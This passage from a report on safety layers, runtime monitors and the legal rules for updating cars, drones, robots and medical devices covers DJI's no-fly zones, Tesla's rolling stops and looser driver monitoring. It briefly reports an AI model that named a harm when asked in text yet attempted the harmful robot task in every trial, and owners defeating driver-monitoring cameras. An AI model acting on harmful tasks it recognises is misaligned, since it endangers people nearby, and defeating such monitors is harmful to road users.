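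*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a more independent layer for cars. It uses its own lidar and fixed rules to check the strip of road the car is about to cover, and it can run on cheap hardware. In simulated turns with a stationary obstacle at the strip's outer edge, it detected the obstacle in every trial and braked in time to avoid a collision. Two simpler ways of marking out the strip detected the obstacle too late or often missed it. The layer still relies on the main system's planned path to locate the strip, so it may check the wrong strip if the car leaves that path.

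*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor trained to predict whether a humanoid robot could stop without falling or hitting something. The simulated results in the table show that raising or lowering the monitor's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

| Monitor and test | Missed hazards | Needless interventions or warnings |
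|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, new simulated scenes | 7.5% of hazardous movements | 8.1% of safe movements |
| Sun and colleagues, cautious setting, simulated | 0.6% of unsafe states | 38% of safe states |
| Sun and colleagues, permissive setting, simulated | 18.5% of unsafe states | 1.1% of safe states |
| Sun and colleagues, physical robot | 5.9% of unsafe states | 30% of safe states |

The rows show different measures, so they can't be used to rank the monitors. Even a low rate of needless interventions can be a nuisance if the monitor makes many decisions. A monitor that checks a robot every second and wrongly stops it in 1% of safe checks would interrupt it about 36 times an hour.

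Sun and colleagues argue that detecting over 99% of unsafe states satisfies the risk reduction required for SIL 2, one of the reliability grades in IEC 61508. But their monitor exceeded 99% only in simulation, at a setting that also flagged 38% of safe states as unsafe. On the physical robot, it detected 94.1% of unsafe states in a test of only five runs, which is useful protection but falls short of SIL 2.

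A reliable monitor can also act too late. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that locks a robot arm's brakes once it has gathered enough evidence of a fault. It raised no alarms in fault-free runs, but in some faulty runs the arm left its safe region within 35 to 39 control steps, before the monitor had enough evidence.

A human driver can be the backup, but needs a warning. *BATON* (2026) used recordings of real driving to test whether AI models could predict when drivers would take over from automated driving. At one false alarm per hour, the best model predicted 28% of takeovers, typically about three seconds ahead. Drivers take over for many reasons, so this figure does not measure how often hazards are missed, but it suggests that a car cannot yet reliably warn its driver in time.

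### Which constraints can move to a simple layer

A simple safety layer is well suited to limits on speed, force, radiation dose and temperature, because a sensor measures a single number, the layer compares it with a fixed maximum, and cutting the power is often a safe response. Enforcing the delivery robot's absolute limit of 3 m/s requires only a wheel sensor and a way to disconnect the motors. Its lower limit near people also requires a scanner to detect nearby objects, but the layer can treat all of them as people.

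Stopping for a school bus is much harder to separate from the main software, because the car has to recognise the bus, read its signals and wait until they end. An emergency brake that only detects obstacles would not have stopped the Waymo cars, because the road beside the bus was open. The cars that drove between cones into closed lanes also had a clear path. A second layer would have to recognise buses and construction zones itself to enforce these rules, so it would need the same kind of training, testing and updates as the main software.

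Shan and colleagues measured a similar boundary in simulation. They gave a conventional collision check the exact shape and position of every object. The check reduced trials with unwanted contact from 52 to 11 out of 400, but it reduced trials in which the robot let something fall only from 56 to 49. Their learned monitor reduced the trials with falls to 25.

Other hazards depend on what the objects are. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), an AI model controlling a low-cost robot arm attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials and completed it in 4. The other attempts failed because the robot was clumsy. When asked about the tasks in text, the same model named the harm and who was at risk. In one log, the model mentioned keeping cats away from a plate of chocolate, which is poisonous to them. A limit on speed or force would not help, because the robot can put the plate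 down slowly and gently.

Engineers can sometimes add a cruder rule that a simple layer can enforce. For example, a separate layer that uses only satellite position and a clock could hold a car to 15 mph near schools at the start and end of the school day. The lower speed would make passing a bus less dangerous, but the layer would not make the car stop for it.

### When stopping causes harm

Many safety layers can respond only by stopping the device. That is safe for a radiation machine, which can switch off its beam, but not for an aircraft in flight or a ventilator keeping a patient breathing. A humanoid robot that suddenly loses power falls over, possibly onto someone, so Sun and colleagues use a backup controller that brings the robot to a stable standing position. Even this controlled stop can fail, because sudden braking on a floor with more grip than usual can tip the robot over its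 own feet. With higher friction in simulation, their monitor recognised 74.7% of unsafe states, down from 88.8%.

Whether needless stops are acceptable depends on where they happen. Suppose an emergency brake stops a car needlessly 100 times for every collision it prevents. If each needless stop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a collision, the 100 stops cause an average of 0.01 collisions for each one prevented. If the chance on a crowded freeway is 1 in 50, they cause an average of two.

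A car's backup safety layer could pull the car over instead of stopping it in its lane, but the layer would then have to find a gap in traffic, steer and recognise the edge of the road. Each added ability makes the layer harder to prove correct and more likely to need updates. Designers therefore have to choose between a simple layer that may stop the car in a dangerous place and a more capable one that is more likely to contain defects.

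People may also weaken a safety layer that gets in their way. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) reports survey answers from 20 robotics experts. About 30% found their robots' default safety measures too limiting for some uses, and 60% had needed to customise them. The survey was small and does not show how many of those changes made a robot less safe.

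## Who may change or remove a constraint, and what does the law require?

A separate safety layer does not stop the manufacturer from removing a constraint, because the manufacturer can change that layer too with a properly signed update. Some manufacturers have relaxed constraints this way, and the law restricts this to varying degrees.

### Drones that no longer enforce no-fly zones

DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, built enforced no-fly zones into its products and later withdrew them. Fortune (2015) described a DJI drone that warned its pilot near a restricted area and would not fly into it. On 13 January 2025, the company turned its US no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones". The app still alerts a pilot near an airport, but the pilot can dismiss the warning and fly on.

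DJI (2025) explains that it introduced the zones in 2013 as a voluntary feature, when drones were new and few rules governed their use. Aviation authorities now publish their own maps and enforce their own rules, and drones broadcast their identity, which makes offenders easier to find. DJI argues that the operator should have final responsibility. It had already made the same change in several European countries in 2024. heise's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* says it is unclear whether US restrictions on DJI's products also influenced the decision.

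On 9 January, four days before the change, a DJI drone collided with a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. The old system had not prevented that flight, but critics cited the collision when DJI made the change. Newsshooter's *DJI Drone Update Eliminates Geofencing, Allowing to Fly in Restricted Zones Unlawfully* called it surprising that the company would make unlawful flights easier so soon afterwards. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) suggested that the collision cast doubt on whether some pilots can follow the rules.

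The critics still have a good argument about careless pilots, because an enforced boundary can stop a drone before a collision, while a broadcast identity helps the police find the pilot afterward. But boundaries also block pilots who have permission to fly, such as firefighters, until someone unlocks their drones. No US law required the boundaries, so DJI could weigh these interests by itself.

### Teslas that rolled through stop signs

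In October 2020, Tesla sent some drivers an update to Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, accelerates and brakes but needs constant human supervision. At junctions where every road has a stop sign, the update let cars pass through at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions. The driver had to switch the feature on, visibility had to be good, and every road at the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

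These conditions made the constraint depend on the car's perception. A car that always stops gives itself and its driver more time to notice a cyclist the car initially missed. With the new feature, failing to detect that cyclist would satisfy the condition for driving on without stopping.

NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature. Tesla then decided to recall 53,822 cars, 15 months after the original update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reports. However, Tesla accepts in its filing that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

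Tesla disabled the feature with another over-the-air update and committed to keeping it disabled in later releases. *Vehicle may fail to stop at stop sign* (2022), an entry in a recall database, gives a completion rate of 100%. A recall under US law therefore restored a constraint that Tesla had deliberately relaxed, but only after drivers had been able to use the feature for more than a year.

### Updates that loosened driver monitoring

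FSD is safe only if a driver is ready to take over, so the car uses a cabin camera to check whether the driver is watching the road. Several updates have weakened those checks or the warnings that support them.

A 2024 Tesla update changed the alert for cameras hindered by fog, glare or dust from red to yellow and removed its chime, according to NHTSA's letter to the company, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency is investigating nine crashes in poor visibility and has asked Tesla what evidence supported the change. It has not concluded that the change caused any of the crashes.

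In 2025, another update made the cabin camera less sensitive to brief glances away from the road. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update* reports that the official release notes did not mention the change. Owners noticed it, and Tesla vice-president Ashok Elluswamy confirmed it and called it "much needed".

In December 2025, a driver asked Musk whether the latest version allowed texting. He replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, notes that texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state and that Tesla's own manual warned against using handheld devices.

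Monitoring loosened again in May 2026, at least in the standard driving mode. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.3.3 driver monitoring* (2026) describes a test in which a driver scrolled on a phone for about 80 seconds without a warning. At 100 km/h, a car covers 2.2 kilometres in that time. In early June, Tesla's release notes for a revised version described better eye tracking, and in a test of that version the faster driving modes gave earlier warnings. These were one reviewer's drives, so they cannot show how the system responds to drivers in general.

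Musk argued that people want to text and that Tesla would look closely at its safety figures before allowing it. Too many needless warnings may also encourage drivers to bypass the monitor. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* reports that some owners already bypass the monitor by hanging a folded banknote over the camera or wearing sunglasses to defeat the eye tracking.

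Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Rogelberg that earlier safety assessments no longer apply once drivers are allowed to do other things while driving. For example, suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and an attentive driver corrects 99 out of 100. The car then crashes once per million miles. If a texting driver corrects only 90 out of 100, the car crashes once per 100,000 miles with the same software. Good statistics from attentive drivers would not show this increase. Two senators also called Tesla's safety statistics misleading and incomplete, citing a Reuters investigation, in a letter to NHTSA that the Office of Senator Markey (2026) released.

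Another criticism is that Tesla appears to encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to warn the company that a function that appeared to do this contradicted its instructions that drivers must stay attentive. In September 2026, Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi raised a similar objection to the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he cited 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas. The videos show that drivers can sleep while the system runs, but not how often they do.

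### Owners who change the limits

Owners also remove constraints. Hobbyists have written firmware that raises the top speed of electric scooters above the 20 or 25 km/h that many European countries allow. Raising the speed from 25 to 35 km/h nearly doubles the energy of a collision. Other programmers have sold software that removes altitude limits and no-fly zones from DJI drones.

Some owners change a device because the approved version does not meet their needs. Some people with diabetes wanted older Medtronic insulin pumps because the pumps accept radio commands from other devices, which let them build systems that adjust their insulin automatically. In 2019, Medtronic recalled the pumps because an attacker could send such commands too.

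Code signing and secure boot can block most unofficial firmware, but they can also block independent repairers. A lock intended for safety can even break a safety constraint. Suppose only the manufacturer can change the delivery robot's wheel-size setting, and the manufacturer has gone out of business. If a technician fits larger wheels, the robot will underestimate its speed and exceed its speed limit near people.

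US copyright law generally forbids breaking software locks, but since 2015 exemptions have allowed owners to break them to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify their vehicles. The exemptions do not make it legal to sell tools for breaking the locks. A separate safety law forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair businesses to knowingly disable equipment that a federal safety standard requires, but it does not cover owners who work on their own cars.

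The conflict became public in Massachusetts, where voters approved a law in 2020 that gave owners and independent garages remote access to their cars' mechanical data. In June 2023, NHTSA told carmakers not to comply, because an attacker could use such access to command the steering or brakes. Two months later, the agency accepted a compromise in which garages connect over a short-range wireless link. An attacker would then have to be near the car, so one attack could not reach a whole fleet.

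The same idea works for other devices. A manufacturer can let anyone replace parts, read fault codes and calibrate the wheel size, while keeping the speed limit in a separate signed file. After a repair, the device can test whether the limit still holds. This approach locks less of the device, although a determined owner can still replace the whole controller.

### What the rules require when software changes

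The table compares six sets of rules as of December 2026.

| Rules | Main devices | What must happen when safety-relevant software changes | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | Cars, lorries, buses and trailers | The manufacturer checks whether the change affects an approval, and seeks an extension or new approval if it does | In force since January 2021, applied in stages |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected products, but not cars, certified aircraft or medical devices | A substantial modification needs a new assessment of the product's security | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
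| EU Machinery Regulation | Industrial robots and other machines | Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties | From 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | A substantial modification needs a new assessment, but changes planned in the first one do not | Originally August 2027 for AI in regulated products, with a proposed delay to August 2028 |
| US medical device law | Medical devices | A significant change needs a new submission, unless an authorised plan covers it | Plans in law since December 2022 |
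| US vehicle recall law | Road vehicles | No advance approval, but the manufacturer must report and repair safety defects | In force |

#### UN Regulation 156

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs software updates for vehicles in countries that apply it, which include the EU members, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not the United States. An authority audits the manufacturer's system for managing updates. The manufacturer then judges whether each update affects a feature that an authority has approved, such as the brakes. itemis, a software consultancy, notes that the rules also cover updates that a workshop installs by cable.

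Each approved system can have an identification number, called an RXSWIN, that stands for a known set of software versions. For example, if a software update affects the approval of a braking system numbered B-7, the manufacturer obtains an extension of the approval and changes the number to B-8. An inspector can read the number from the car and check which software should be installed, which helps to detect unrecorded changes. The number does not show whether the brakes work.

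A weakness of the audit is that the manufacturer first judges what an update affects. The new predictions Waymo introduced in August 2025 made its cars drive past school buses, which the company had not expected. A manufacturer in the same position could honestly but wrongly record that an update does not affect an approved function.

The EU is still phasing in the regulation. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, it first applied to some new vehicle types in July 2022. From July 2026 it also covers new complete vehicles whose manufacturers send updates that affect approved features. Vehicles that one company finishes on another's base follow in July 2029.

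According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, Germany reported a case in which assessment and enforcement were difficult because one authority had certified the manufacturer's update system and another had approved the vehicle. Germany proposed that the same authority do both. The United Kingdom objected that this would have "huge consequences" for manufacturers that use several authorities.

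The rules linking an update to the approvals it affects are also unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a plan to add software identification to the separate rules for brakes, steering and automated driving. The plan would let a manufacturer obtain different approvals for software in cars already on the road and in new cars. More than five years after the regulation took effect, officials were therefore still working out how to record which version of a car an approval covers.

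#### The EU's rules for products, machines and AI

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. The manufacturer must send a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final one within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. These duties have applied since September 2026, including to products already on the market. They begin only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used a flaw, so the publication of research on the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots would not alone have required the company to report it.

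The act also sets the general five-year minimum for updates from December 2027, but the support period must reflect how long people can expect to use the product. A robot built to last 15 years should therefore receive longer support. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must provide security updates separately from new functions, so an owner could close a security hole without accepting a looser speed limit. A security fix that reduces risk and leaves the product's purpose unchanged generally does not count as a substantial modification, so it should not need a new assessment.

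The Machinery Regulation addresses physical limits more directly. Manufacturers must set the limits of safety functions in their risk assessments, and neither operators nor a machine that learns may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. For software-based safety systems, the machine must keep a record of interventions and of new safety software versions for five years after each upload. An investigator could use that record to find out when a robot lost its speed limit.

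Its definition of substantial modification is narrow, however. The manufacturer must not have planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase a risk and make new protective measures necessary, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety controls. A warehouse owner who reprograms a robot to move faster, and therefore has to add a light barrier and change the robot's safety controls, could take on the manufacturer's legal duties. A speed increase that the manufacturer planned from the start would not meet the definition, although the manufacturer must still show that the machine is safe at that speed.

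The AI Act also uses the term "substantial modification" for an unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Whether a change qualifies depends on its effects, which are hard to predict for a trained model. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions sharply increased the share of harmful requests that several models obeyed. A developer who tested only the model's usefulness could make a substantial modification without knowing it. The EU mostly leaves such requirements for cars and aircraft to the rules for those sectors.

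In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the delay to August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. The delay gives manufacturers time to prepare tests, but it also means AI-controlled machines are on the market for longer without being subject to these specific duties.

#### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the agency review some future changes when it first authorises the device. The plan has three parts:

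1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with limits that each new version must meet.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

For example, the plan for a program that finds strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on scans from more hospitals if each new version still detects at least 95% of strokes in a separate test set and raises no more false alarms. The manufacturer could release a version that meets both conditions without a new submission, but not one that detects only 94% of strokes. A change outside the plan, such as using the program to find tumours, would need its own review.

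Such a plan comes close to a written promise that a constraint will persist, because someone states the constraint before the updates begin and tests every version against it. The plan still depends on a good test set. If the set contains no scans of children, an update could make the program worse for them without breaking any condition in the plan.

#### American recalls

US carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't need permission to release an update. This lets them repair cars quickly, but it also lets them loosen a constraint and defend the decision afterwards. If they find a safety defect, they must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair it free of charge, even if the repair is a software download. The law can treat an intended feature as a defect, as it did with the rolling stops.

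In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA tried to limit that freedom by asking Tesla to list every relevant change to how FSD detects and warns of poor visibility, including any planned for the next 120 days. For each change, Tesla must explain the effect on safety and say whether it will file a recall and, if not, why. Failing to answer properly can cost Tesla up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million. The letter does not give NHTSA the power to approve planned changes.

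A recall does not guarantee that the repair works. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to make drivers pay more attention while using Autopilot, its simpler assistance system. By the following May, NHTSA had opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was effective, according to its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). The agency has since opened a similar inquiry into Waymo's school-bus fix.

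The manufacturer can also change the constraint again once an investigation ends. After low-speed crashes, NHTSA investigated Tesla's Smart Summon feature, which lets an owner move a car through a car park by phone. The Miami Herald reports that the agency closed its inquiry after updates improved the feature. A Tesla update in May 2026 then raised the feature's speed from 6 to 8 mph, which increases the energy of a collision by 78%. The higher speed may be safe with the improved software, but US law does not require Tesla to prove this to the regulator before release.

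### Can regulators certify a product that changes every month?

The security engineer Ross Anderson argued that one-time certification cannot work for such products. In 2016 he studied cars, medical devices and electricity equipment for the European Commission with Éireann Leverett and Richard Clayton. In a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, he wrote that engineers had learned to build two kinds of fairly secure system. Phones and laptops are complex and exposed to attack, so their makers patch them often and abandon them after a few years. Safety-critical machines had stayed simple, stable and thoroughly tested, with little contact with the internet.

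A connected car is both kinds of system. If its maker never changes the certified software, newly discovered vulnerabilities stay open, but if the maker patches it every month, the certificate soon no longer matches the software in the cars. Anderson concluded that manufacturers would have to keep the safety evidence up to date throughout a product's life, and that regulators would need security expertise to check it.

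The long life of vehicles makes this harder. Anderson asked how a company that writes navigation code for a 2020 car would patch it in 2040 or 2050. He rejected scrapping cars early because building a car causes about as much carbon pollution as the fuel it burns in its lifetime. He estimated that cutting the average car's life from 200,000 miles to 70,000 would triple the industry's emissions.

A reader of Anderson's post described the opposite danger. A certificate is supposed to show that a system does what it should and nothing else. A security patch restores confidence that the system does nothing else, but it also changes the system, which casts doubt on whether it still does what it should. Approving every patch again could address that doubt, but it would add to the delay in organisations that already leave many known holes open for months.

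The delivery robot shows how much that delay can matter. In the earlier example, its speed limit broke an average of 0.6 times in ten years and each repair took two months, which left it without the limit for 1.2 months. Suppose a regulator now reviews every update, which prevents half of the breaks but adds two months to each repair. The expected time without the limit is then

0.3 × 4 = 1.2 months

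so the review achieves nothing by this measure. If the regulator instead lets the manufacturer send urgent repairs at once and reviews them afterwards, the time falls to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 months.

This favours different rules for different changes. A fix that restores a constraint should go out quickly, while an update that relaxes one can usually wait, since limiting a robot to 1.5 m/s for another two months harms few people. DJI's warnings, Tesla's rolling stops and the quieter visibility alert would all have taken the slower route.

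Sorting updates this way requires knowing what each one does. The A320 software that regulators prohibited in November 2025 was meant to improve protection in flight, so it might have qualified for the faster route. A manufacturer using that route should therefore have to show that the final software passes the tests for its other constraints too, even if the full review comes later.
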